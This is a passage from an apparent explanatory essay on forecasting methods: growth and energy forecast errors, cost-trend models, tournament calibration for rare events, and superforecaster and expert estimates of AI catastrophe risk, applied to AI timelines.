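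The experts had no weight in the targets for 2030 and full weight from 2200 onward. Their weight rose linearly between those years, so it was about 12% in 2050 and 41% in 2100. Most AI timelines concern the period before 2050, when the combined projection relies almost entirely on the model.

Reweighting can make the model's poor futures more likely, but it can't add a type of event that the model never simulated. An expert who lowered the 1st percentile to account for nuclear war may therefore add probability to a future in which growth is merely weak for a very long time.

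The effect of errors in the tails of a growth forecast depends on what the forecast is used for. Rennert and colleagues calculated the social cost of carbon with and without the highest and lowest 1% of projected global incomes. With future damage discounted at a fixed 2% a year, removing these extremes lowered the cost from $1,557 to $450 a ton. When the discount rate rose with economic growth, so that a dollar of damage counted for less in a very rich future, removing them lowered it only from $168.4 to $167.9.

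### The 2018 comparison

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) also compares a survey of economists with a statistical method, for growth to 2100. Like Müller and colleagues' later model, the method relies on slow movements in past growth. In 2015 slides on the study's design, Christensen argued that the process behind productivity growth changes over time, so simulations from historical data may not be informative enough.

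The survey was designed to collect percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. In the earlier example, a 4% chance of disaster lowered the 10th percentile by 0.15 points and the 1st by 1.1 points. The study is therefore better suited to measuring ordinary uncertainty about growth than the risk of a catastrophe.

Its main estimate for global income per person was a median of 2.1% a year with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Here it is beside the later figures:

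| Forecast | Median growth | Range | Chance of falling within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 study, world, 2010–2100 | 2.1% | 1.0% to 3.2% | About 68%, if bell-shaped |
| Müller model, world, next 100 years | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.0% | 67% |
| Müller model, common path, next 100 years | 1.9% | 0.9% to 2.7% | 67% |
| 2021 panel, OECD, 2020–2300 | – | −0.6% to 4.4% | 98% |

The two forecasts for the world are very close, but they are not independent. Both draw on much of the same historical record, and one statistical approach influenced both. The 2021 panel also received historical growth data before answering. If the past century was unusually lucky or unlucky, the experts and the models could all be wrong in the same direction.

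Two careful studies three years apart gave very different impressions of how likely extreme greenhouse gas outcomes were once growth was fed into climate forecasts. Christensen and colleagues found a probability of more than 35% that concentrations would exceed those in the most severe standard scenario. In the 2021 project, a separate panel on emissions gave a 99th percentile well below that scenario's emissions until the middle of the next century. Much of the gap is probably because the later panel forecast yearly emissions rather than concentrations and allowed for future climate policy.

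Neither comparison can show which method is more accurate, because the outcomes, unlike those of many older energy forecasts, are still decades away. The 2021 panel's first forecast date is 2050. Even then there will be only one figure for OECD income, and if it falls within everyone's 90% range, it will provide almost no evidence about whether the experts gave the right probability to a war.

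## Energy forecasts compared with what happened

Many older energy forecasts can already be scored, unlike forecasts of economic growth to 2100, because American forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s often chose the year 2000 as their end point. A macro-shock struck in between. In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and a second oil crisis followed in 1979.

### What forecasters expected for 2000

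Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared such forecasts with the 103 exajoules of primary energy that the United States used in 2000. (Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before anyone turns it into electricity. An exajoule is the energy in about 24 million tonnes of oil.)

| Forecast | Date | Projected use in 2000 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
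| *Resources in America's Future*, middle projection | 1963 | 141 exajoules | 37% |
| Last official forecast before the embargo | Before October 1973 | 201 exajoules | 95% |
| Revision by one of its authors | 1975 | 172 exajoules | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson's economic model | 1979 | 168 exajoules | 63% |

Other forecasters did no better. The US Department of Energy reviewed dozens of projections from the 1970s, and actual energy use was at the very bottom of their range. Craig and colleagues name one exception, a scenario by Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency. Many of the forecasters were extending the same pattern, so their misses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be.

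For decades, energy use had risen in step with GDP, and the last official forecast before the embargo was that it would keep growing by 3.6% a year. The oil crises made companies and governments pay attention to efficiency, and energy use stopped rising in step with GDP. The economy also grew more slowly than forecasters had expected.

A forecaster in 1972 who foresaw the embargo might have treated it as a delay, as AI forecasters usually treat a war. If energy use had stalled for two years and then returned to its old growth rate, it would have reached 187 exajoules in 2000, still 82% above the actual 103. The stall would have had to last 19 years to produce the actual figure. The embargo ended in March 1974, but the response to it permanently lowered the growth rate. The formula with a hazard and a delay probability can represent such a shock only if the forecaster counts a permanently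 slower trend as a very long delay.

Knowing about the shock helped little. The 1975 revision took account of higher prices and new government policies, but removed less than a third of the original error. Hudson and Jorgenson had seen six years of the response and assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that were close to the real ones, but they still overestimated consumption by 63%. Sanstad and others, cited by Craig and colleagues, could make similar models from 1980 produce the right consumption only with energy prices set several times higher than the real ones. Sanstad's explanation was that the models could not represent technology improving in response to events.

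The same could happen after a war over Taiwan. A forecaster who knew that the chip factories had closed would still have to guess how quickly other countries could build new ones and how far researchers could reduce their need for chips. The record of energy forecasts suggests that such guesses can be badly wrong even years after the shock.

In the 1960s, energy use grew faster than *Resources in America's Future* had projected, and after the 1973 oil embargo it grew more slowly than projected. By 1980 the two errors had cancelled out, so a check in that year alone would have made the forecast look almost perfect. The lead author, Hans Landsberg, acknowledged in a review two decades after the study that he had not anticipated the embargo.

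Some trends would have hit a limit even without a shock. In the 1960s Chauncey Starr extrapolated the 2.6% annual growth in the share of primary energy used to generate electricity. His trend reached 50% in 2000, when the actual share was 33%, and would have passed 100% in 2027. The California Energy Commission did better by looking at what people used electricity for. By the late 1970s nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so the commission correctly expected growth in demand to slow.

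A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. Craig and colleagues point out that a warning may lead people to avoid the problem, and that some of these forecasts did influence policy, according to interviews with people involved. Some of the overestimate may therefore be due to people heeding the warnings. A forecast of rapid AI progress would look wrong for the same reason if governments slowed that progress in response.

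### Building a range from old errors

A range around a forecast must be wide enough to be useful. If errors are normally distributed, the outcome should fall more than two standard deviations from the forecast 4.6% of the time, and more than four only once in about 16,000 forecasts. In 1994 Shlyakhter and co-authors used past errors to build probability distributions for American energy forecasts. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) cites their work as evidence that extreme errors are frequent in the field, but notes that they did not check whether their intervals were calibrated.

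Frequent surprises can mean that the true distribution has heavy tails, as the distribution of war sizes does, or just that forecasters make their ranges too narrow. If the true distribution is normal but a forecaster's standard deviation is half what it should be, 4.6% of outcomes will fall more than four of the forecaster's standard deviations from the mean.

An empirical prediction interval avoids asking forecasters how uncertain they are. Kaack and colleagues applied the method to the *Annual Energy Outlook*, a yearly set of projections from the US Energy Information Administration:

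1. Collect old forecasts and the outcomes. They used the editions from 1982 to 2016 and 18 quantities, such as oil prices, coal production and electricity sales.
2. Calculate each error and group the errors by horizon, so that all the five-year-ahead errors are together. For most quantities the error is forecast/outcome − 1. For prices it is the natural logarithm of forecast/outcome, because prices can rise much further than they can fall.
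3. Turn the errors at each horizon into a distribution, either by using the errors as they are or by fitting a normal curve with the same standard deviation.
4. Place that distribution around the newest forecast.
5. Test the method by building the distributions from early errors only and scoring them on later outcomes.

The logarithmic errors in ten-year oil price forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.965. If the newest forecast is $80 a barrel, the normal curve gives a 68% chance of a price between about $30 and $210 and a 95% chance of one between $12 and $530. Petroleum consumption is much easier to forecast. The forecast errors had a standard deviation of 13%, so the 95% range runs from about 20% below the forecast to 35% above it.

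Kaack and colleagues built the distributions from data up to 2002 and tested them on the editions from 2003 to 2014. They left out 2009 because that year's updated forecast came without alternative scenarios. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which works like a Brier score added up over every possible threshold. For each threshold, it squares the difference between the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher and what happened (1 if the outcome was no higher, 0 if it was higher). Lower scores are better, and for a forecast without a range, the score is the absolute error.

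They compared four ways of building the distribution:

| Distribution | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Normal curve fitted to past errors | 9 |
| Past errors, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Normal curve fitted to past changes in the quantity itself | 3 |
| Past errors as they are | 2 |

Using the unshifted errors worked badly because it corrects for past bias, which rarely continued. An AI forecaster whose last few predicted dates were too late therefore has only weak reasons to move the next one earlier by the same amount.

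For every quantity, the best of the four methods scored significantly better than the official high and low scenarios, which on average contained only 14% of the outcomes. This is a weak test, because the agency designed the scenarios to show what happens when an assumption changes, not to cover a stated share of outcomes. Kaack and colleagues also tested a more generous reading of the scenarios, treating the most distant one as one standard deviation from the forecast. The best method still scored significantly better for every quantity except petroleum consumption.

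The test was small, with 11 forecasts at the shortest horizons and five at nine years, and errors in neighbouring years tend to be similar. The score also only ranks methods against each other, so the best-scoring method's 90% ranges may not contain 90% of outcomes.

### Shocks missing from the record

An empirical interval assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. The error record for the *Annual Energy Outlook* starts with the 1982 edition, after both oil crises, so it doesn't include the errors that the 1973 embargo caused in earlier forecasts. Intervals taken directly from past errors can't extend beyond the largest one. Intervals based on a normal curve can, but the curve gives extreme outcomes very little probability.

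If a shock has a 2% chance of occurring each year, even a 30-year record has a 55% chance of containing none. The chance of a shock over the next ten years is 18%. If a forecaster builds a 90% range from a record without shocks, and a shock always pushes the result outside that range, the range covers only about 74% of outcomes.

The forecaster can correct for this by adding the missing shock separately, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did with their factors for war and depression. But the record of past errors may already include some shocks. The test years in Kaack and colleagues' study included the 2008 financial crisis and the American shale boom, which raised oil production faster than many editions had projected. A forecaster who used errors from those years would need a smaller allowance for a financial crash.

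### A cost trend as a random walk

Energy demand is a poor parallel for AI in one respect, because it measures how much energy people use, not how quickly a technology improves. Technology costs are a closer parallel. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well past cost trends predict later costs and derived a formula for the expected size of the errors.

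People usually extend an exponential trend by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of past costs. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random disturbance with standard deviation K. Each disturbance permanently shifts the path. After a crash, the straight line predicts a full catch-up, while the random walk predicts a permanent delay, which is roughly what Cerra and Saxena found for whole economies.

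To forecast, take the latest cost and add the average yearly change over the past m years for each year ahead. The expected squared error at a horizon of τ years, measured in units of the estimated K², is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future disturbances, which would accumulate even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year. The fraction in front allows for the uncertainty in K itself, and it is close to 1 unless the record is very short. Taking the square root gives the typical error, in multiples of the estimated K:

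| Horizon | 5 past changes | 15 past changes | 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 20 years | 14.1 | 7.4 | 6.0 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They used 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes.

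The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's disturbance carry over into the next. They chose a carry-over of 0.63 because it fitted the errors, and it matched them well at almost every horizon. Direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, and 0.63 was chosen to fit, so the match in the size of the errors is weak evidence for the model. The match in how the errors grew with the horizon is stronger evidence, since one adjustable number had to fit 20 horizons at once.

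They used the result to forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Using 33 past changes, they gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They concluded that breaks in trends happen but are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

This conclusion depends on which technologies were in the test. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude it, and expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades. Someone who picks a promising technology in advance will probably make larger errors than the formula predicts.

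The data also contain fewer macro-shocks than one might expect from 53 technologies. Thirty-nine of the technologies are chemicals or metals, and the prices for many of these come from a book published in 1972, so those records stop just before the first oil crisis. The 79-year record for American milk supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts under the paper's counting rule. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight did not change the results much.

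A second model is a limited check on a forecast because it can make similar errors. Wright's law predicts costs from cumulative production, while Moore's law, in this literature, means any exponential improvement over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two laws' errors and finds that they have the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. AI forecasts that extend a trend over time and those that extend a trend in computing power could well fail together too, since a chip shortage would upset both.

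### Experts and models on the costs of 2019

Historical tests of models don't show whether experts would have done better. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) tests both kinds of forecast against observed costs for six energy technologies. The expert forecasts are ranges for future costs that experts gave in earlier studies. The model forecasts are ranges for 2019, generated as of various past years using Moore's law or Wright's law.

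The models' ranges contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Both sets of ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a research centre involved in the study. A calibrated method's ranges should therefore contain about 90% of outcomes. The models' medians were closer to the observed cost than the experts' medians for five of the six technologies. All the forecasts were for ten years ahead or less.

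The result is consistent with *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), which reports that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside their ranges. But the test covered just six technologies. Even a perfectly calibrated method would have only a 53% chance of capturing all six costs in its ranges if the costs were independent, which they were not. Meng and colleagues think policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once.

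Those changes lowered costs, and both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. For example, Berkeley Lab found that in American onshore wind, the learning rate (the percentage by which costs fall when cumulative production doubles) averaged 35% to 46% over five years, two to four times the long-term rate. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

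The energy record is a reason to doubt that surprises mostly delay AI. Government support for clean energy was a large shock from outside the trend, and it made progress faster than forecast. A forecaster in 2009 who had lowered the expected rate of progress to allow for wars and crashes would have been even further off. This may not apply to a war that destroys factories, but it supports the critics who told Allyn-Feuer and Sanders to include shocks that speed AI up.

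Experts may do better on questions they know more about. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and others in which experts rated how complex a technology's design was and how much customers needed it customised. The researchers then matched those ratings to learning rates from similar technologies. When they tested the method on solar and onshore wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. This approach changes what experts are asked to judge, whereas Cooke's classical model tries to find experts who can judge uncertainty. For a war over Taiwan, a forecaster could ask an engineer how long it takes to equip a new chip factory, then use the answer to estimate the delay to AI.

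### How far these methods fit AI

Some AI trends suit the Farmer and Lafond model fairly well. METR's measure of task length has grown roughly exponentially. The record is short, with only six yearly changes from 2019 to 2025, but the formula allows for this by widening the forecast range. If the trend continues, AI would reach tasks that take a working month about four years after it reached one-hour tasks.

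The likely error in that date depends on how irregular AI progress is compared with its speed. K was about half the yearly improvement for transistors and about equal to it for DNA sequencing. With a carry-over of 0.63, these ratios give typical errors of 1.6 and 3.2 years in a four-year forecast. Adding an independent 2% annual hazard of a three-year delay raises the errors to only about 1.8 and 3.3 years, so over four years ordinary irregularity in the trend matters much more than the risk of war.

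The calculation assumes that the trend keeps its form, which nobody can confirm from a few years of data. In Lifland's 2025 model, switching from a constant doubling time to one that steadily shortens halved the predicted time until a superhuman coder. Forecasts for young energy technologies have the same problem. *The structure of technological learning* finds that reasonable models of the equipment for making hydrogen from water can give very different cost projections even when they assume the same learning rate.

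Changing measures are a more serious obstacle. A kilowatt-hour was the same in 2010 as in 1980, but Farmer and Lafond had trouble even with television sets, because later sets were much better products. AI researchers replace a test once systems score near the top, and the new test has different tasks.

Even a perfect forecast of task length would not give the date of a milestone such as the superhuman coder, because the task length it requires is also uncertain. Lifland and Jurkovic chose very different requirements, and at a constant pace the difference moves the date by 28 months. There are no earlier superhuman coders to compare their guesses with, so no error formula covers this disagreement.

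Empirical prediction intervals are even harder to apply, because they require an archive of old forecasts of the same quantity. A ten-year interval requires forecasts that are at least ten years old, and preferably many of them. The AI Futures Project published its first numerical timelines in April 2025, so by November 2026 its forecasts could be checked over at most about a year and a half. It had also changed its milestone and conditions by then, so even those errors would be hard to combine.

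Craig and colleagues use four criteria from Hodges and Dewar for deciding whether a model can be properly validated. The situation must be observable, its structure must stay constant over time, it must not be sensitive to conditions outside the model, and there must be plenty of accurate data. Long-range energy forecasts fail the second and third criteria. AI timelines probably fail them too, since many predict that AI will speed up its own development. They also lack data.

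People's reactions to a forecast can also help it come true. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues note, the chip industry made Moore's law part of its official technology roadmap, so companies planned to keep the trend going. AI companies could use a forecast of rapid progress as a target in the same way.

Kaack, Apt and colleagues suggest in *The Applicability of Empirical Prediction Intervals to Energy Forecasting* that their findings could transfer to other fields with similar limitations. AI forecasters could start building a suitable record now with quantities that keep the same meaning from year to year, such as the number of AI chips sold or the price of a fixed amount of computation. If several groups published one-year and two-year forecasts of these quantities every quarter, they would have dozens of forecast errors within five years. Most of the errors would come from overlapping periods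 and the same few models. If no war or crash happened in those five years, the record would also contain no evidence about how much such a shock delays AI.

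## What forecasting tournaments show about small probabilities and long horizons

People who forecast AI have few old predictions to check, but forecasting tournaments have produced thousands in other fields. Organisers ask for the probabilities of events whose outcomes will soon be known, then score the answers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the risk of war over Taiwan partly from the forecasts of superforecasters, who earn that title in these tournaments. How much weight to give such estimates depends on whether skill at forecasting a few months ahead carries over to rare events and distant dates.

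### Accuracy over months

The best evidence comes from four years of tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how five university-based teams competed to submit the most accurate daily probabilities on political and economic questions. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, looked for talented forecasters, trained them and combined their answers.

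In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report that the project's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals. The rivals included an official control group and a prediction market for analysts who could read classified information. Tetlock and Mellers belonged to the winning team, but IARPA oversaw the data and the scoring.

Strong incentives and professional experience do not guarantee such results. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. It found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. The study was not a tournament and used different questions, so its results are not directly comparable with the tournament results.

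IARPA asked forecasters, for example, whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013 and how many people would die in naval clashes in the South China Sea. The organisers chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They left out questions such as whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people tomorrow, because nearly everyone would answer correctly and the scores would not separate good forecasters from bad ones.

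This was a sensible way to find skilled people quickly, but it meant the tournaments hardly tested rare events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters could produce teams able to deal with tail risks. They expect the benefit of those methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

### Calibration below 5%

Tournament forecasters give many probabilities below 5%, often because a deadline is near. Someone who puts 2% on a government falling by Friday mostly needs to know that only a couple of days remain and there is no sign of unrest. Putting 2% on a major war next year requires a different kind of judgement, and success on questions with near deadlines is weak evidence of that skill.

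Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, collected 6,707 questions from the public platforms Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, about half of which had been resolved. They describe the crowd's combined forecasts as well calibrated. But good calibration overall does not establish how often events given a 1% or 3% chance happen. If events the crowd put at 1% actually happened 3% of the time, the point on a calibration chart would be only two percentage points from the ideal line, although the risk would be three times the crowd's estimate.

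Detecting such an error takes a large sample. Suppose a platform has 500 independent forecasts of 2%, and ten of the events happen, which is the number expected. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 3.7%. Many real questions also overlap, as the Taiwan questions did, so 500 of them may contain far less evidence than 500 independent ones.

*What are we weighting for?* (2020) argues that absolute errors are smaller for low probabilities but relative errors are larger. If a record is expected to contain 100 events, the count will typically be off by about 10%. If it is expected to contain four, the typical error is 50%. If the record is so short that it is expected to contain only a tenth of an event, it will contain none or one 99.5% of the time, so the estimated rate will almost always be either zero or ten times too high.

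The paper suggests that a cautious person may give rare events a higher probability than the data support. That can be sensible when buying insurance, but a forecaster who rounds up the probabilities of war, pandemic and depression to be safe will predict a later date for AI's arrival than the evidence justifies.

### How many questions separate 1% from 3%

The logarithmic score gives a way to calculate how much evidence is needed. Suppose Carla gives 1% to each of a long series of independent events, David gives 3%, and the true rate is 1%. Using natural logarithms, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* does, their scores differ as follows:

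- When an event does not happen, Carla does better by ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.0204. This is the outcome 99% of the time.
- When an event happens, Carla does worse by ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.0986. This is the outcome 1% of the time.

Carla's average advantage per question is

0.99 × 0.0204 − 0.01 × 1.0986 = 0.00922

Carla's total advantage is also the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed outcomes were under her forecasts than under David's. Someone who starts undecided between the two forecasters will favour Carla at odds of 20 to 1 once the total reaches ln 20, or 2.996. On average this takes 2.996/0.00922 = 325 questions.

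The result after exactly 325 questions depends on how many of the events happen:

| Events among 325 | Chance of this count | Odds in favour of 1% over 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 760 to 1 |
| 1 | 13% | 248 to 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 81 to 1 |
| 3 | 22% | 26 to 1 |
| 4 | 18% | 8.6 to 1 |
| 5 | 12% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 6 or more | 11% | Below 1 to 1 |

Even with 325 questions, the evidence reaches 20 to 1 only 59% of the time, and it points towards the wrong forecaster 11% of the time.

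Separating 10% from 30% takes 26 questions, while separating 0.1% from 0.3% takes about 3,300. In both cases the series should contain about three events if the lower probability is correct, so a test depends mainly on observing a few occurrences. A tournament can collect 26 questions of medium difficulty in weeks, but a test of forecasts about major wars has to wait for wars to occur.

The 2% and 4% annual hazards used earlier for a macro-shock are even harder to tell apart. If the true hazard is 2%, the 2% forecast's average advantage in natural-log score is 0.00634 per year, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favor takes about 470 independent years.

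### Taleb's objection and Tetlock's reply

A separate objection is that even a perfectly calibrated probability may be the wrong thing to know. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme events, developed this objection partly with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the superforecasting research. Their 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguishes yes-or-no bets from exposures, where the gain or loss depends on the size of the event. A bet that a war will kill at least a million people pays the same whether it kills one million or fifty million, but the consequences for the world are very different.

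Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the difference in a formula. Let K be a threshold, such as a million deaths, and let P(x) be the chance that the toll exceeds x. Then:

expected toll from events above K = K × P(K) + the area under P(x) beyond K

A tournament question about the threshold measures P(K), which determines only the first term. The second term depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. If P(x) follows a power law with exponent α, the second term equals the first divided by α − 1. With a 5% chance of passing a million deaths, an exponent of 3 gives an expected toll of 75,000, and an exponent of 1.1 gives 550,000. The formula gives an infinite toll when the exponent is 1 or below, and Clauset's exponent for wars was 0.53. In practice, the world's population limits the toll, but the average would still depend mostly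 on the largest wars.

The same paper shows how a small error in probability can become a large error in the estimated size of a war. With Clauset's exponent, the war size that has a 1% chance of being exceeded is eight times the size that has a 3% chance. Someone who cannot tell 1% from 3% could therefore misjudge the size of a one-in-a-hundred war by a factor of eight.

Taleb and his co-authors conclude that skill at yes-or-no questions provides no information about exposure to extreme events. They recommend studying the whole distribution, particularly its tail. They doubt that refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision.

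Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that their programme aimed to give intelligence analysts better answers to short-term questions, not to estimate the tails of distributions. Some of those questions may serve as early warnings of something worse. They also argue that precaution requires probabilities, because people can invent a disastrous story about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, and someone has to decide which stories are too unlikely to act on. They ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 if the intelligence services had raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

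The two sides even disagree about their earlier joint paper. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers say it recognised that the two approaches complement each other, while Taleb and his co-authors say it showed the opposite for variables with heavy tails.

Tetlock's side supports its case with hypothetical curves that roughly match tournament results. To catch half of all real threats, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. How useful this advantage is depends on how common the threats are:

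| Share of cases that are real threats | Alarms that are correct, superforecasters | Alarms that are correct, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57% | 41% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

At a base rate of 1%, superforecasters are still about twice as efficient, but 97% of their alarms are false. A government may accept that many false alarms only if the precaution is cheap.

Taleb's objection has less force for AI timelines than for insurance. Whether AI will arrive by 2043 is a yes-or-no question, so a war that delays AI by fifty years counts the same as one that delays it just past 2043. But the size of wars still affects the probability of a delay, because "a war" could mean anything from a naval clash to the destruction of the chip industry. The objection also applies fully to any estimate of the average delay in years, which a few extreme cases could dominate.

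Both sides' examples would change an AI forecast only slightly. If the forecast starts at 50% and half of all shocks derail AI, raising the chance of a shock from 15% to 17% lowers the forecast by 0.5 percentage points, and raising it from 1% to 10% lowers the forecast by 2.25 points.

Sarma and colleagues are closer to Taleb on planning. They advise governments to prepare for events such as a Taiwan crisis even when they seem unlikely, and to spend less effort debating precise probabilities. Planners can follow that advice, but a forecaster whose published date allows for shocks has to assign them some probability.

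### Checking the tail of a forecast

Even if forecasters gave whole distributions, as Taleb recommends, the tails would be hard to check with ordinary scores. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts, can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. A forecaster could copy the true distribution up to some extreme point, change everything beyond it and still get almost the same average score. The paper also proves that combining several scoring rules does not solve the problem.

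Two checks have been proposed for forecasts of outcomes above a high threshold. The occurrence check compares how often outcomes pass the threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would. The severity check compares how far those outcomes exceed the threshold with how far the forecasts implied they would.

If a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a war with more than 100,000 deaths and a 1% chance to one with more than a million, the forecast implies that a quarter of the wars that pass the lower threshold will also pass the higher one. A war that kills exactly a million people would therefore fall at the 75th percentile of the forecast for wars above 100,000 deaths. Over many forecasts, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. If most of them fall above 90, the forecaster has underestimated how bad such wars become.

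A forecast can pass the check on frequency and fail the one on severity, or the reverse. Someone who always doubles the true chance of exceeding a high threshold and every higher one describes severity perfectly but predicts twice as many disasters as happen. In another of the paper's examples, a forecaster is right on average about how often extremes occur but can't tell which cases are riskiest. Whenever an extreme outcome occurs, this forecaster has underestimated its likely size.

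Allen and colleagues applied the checks to forecasts of European rainfall, where new outcomes arrive constantly. For war, the forecaster in the example would need about 500 independent forecasts to see twenty cases above the lower threshold. AI forecasters would also have to replace the single probability that a war derails AI with a distribution for, say, the months of chip production lost. They could test their skill on interruptions in other supply chains, which happen more often.

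### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Long-range forecasts are hard to study because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. They can sometimes score old predictions instead, but many are too vague. Open Philanthropy also points out that the data needed to score a forecast may be unavailable or unreliable, or that an agency may have stopped collecting them by the time the forecast falls due.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, avoided these problems by using numerical forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists and generalists had estimated the chances of nuclear weapons spreading and of national borders changing within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these topics because both change slowly and rarely. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and the researchers analyzed the results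 in 2022 and 2023, according to their manuscript.

Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

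*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* discusses the results and gives an AUC of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on 25-year nuclear weapons forecasts. The specialists' lead here grew with the horizon. Both groups did worse on borders, where even five-year forecasts scored only 0.86, below the generalists' 25-year score for nuclear weapons. No border forecast scored below 0.75.

These are high scores for such long horizons. The discussion tentatively attributes them partly to easier questions than those in other tournaments and partly to unusually gifted participants. A weapons programme also takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise, such as reactors and enrichment plants. The forces that break up a state may also build over years, but the breakup can come suddenly, as it did in the Soviet Union three years after the first forecasts.

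AUC depends only on how forecasters rank cases, so dividing every probability by ten would leave the score unchanged. For example, someone who gave 30% to a country that built a bomb and 10% to one that did not would get the same score as someone who gave 3% and 1%. An AI forecaster who wants to multiply the risk of war into an estimate needs an accurate probability of war, which a high AUC doesn't guarantee.

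The number of events is also small. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapon in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and few other countries have come close since 1988. A handful of cases can show that specialists knew which countries to worry about, but not whether events they considered 2% likely happened 2% of the time.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe ordinary tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. In the same year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a different kind of contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It lasted from June to October and brought together 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives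 these two figures the other way round, but its tables count 88 superforecasters.)

Participants worked through four stages of discussion and revision, first alone and then in teams. They could win prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring because they could not wait for outcomes. Each person gave a forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and scored higher the more accurate those predictions were.

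These were the median answers on AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. By 2030, it is 200 times as high, though both 2030 figures are tiny. The expert medians come from only about 30 people.

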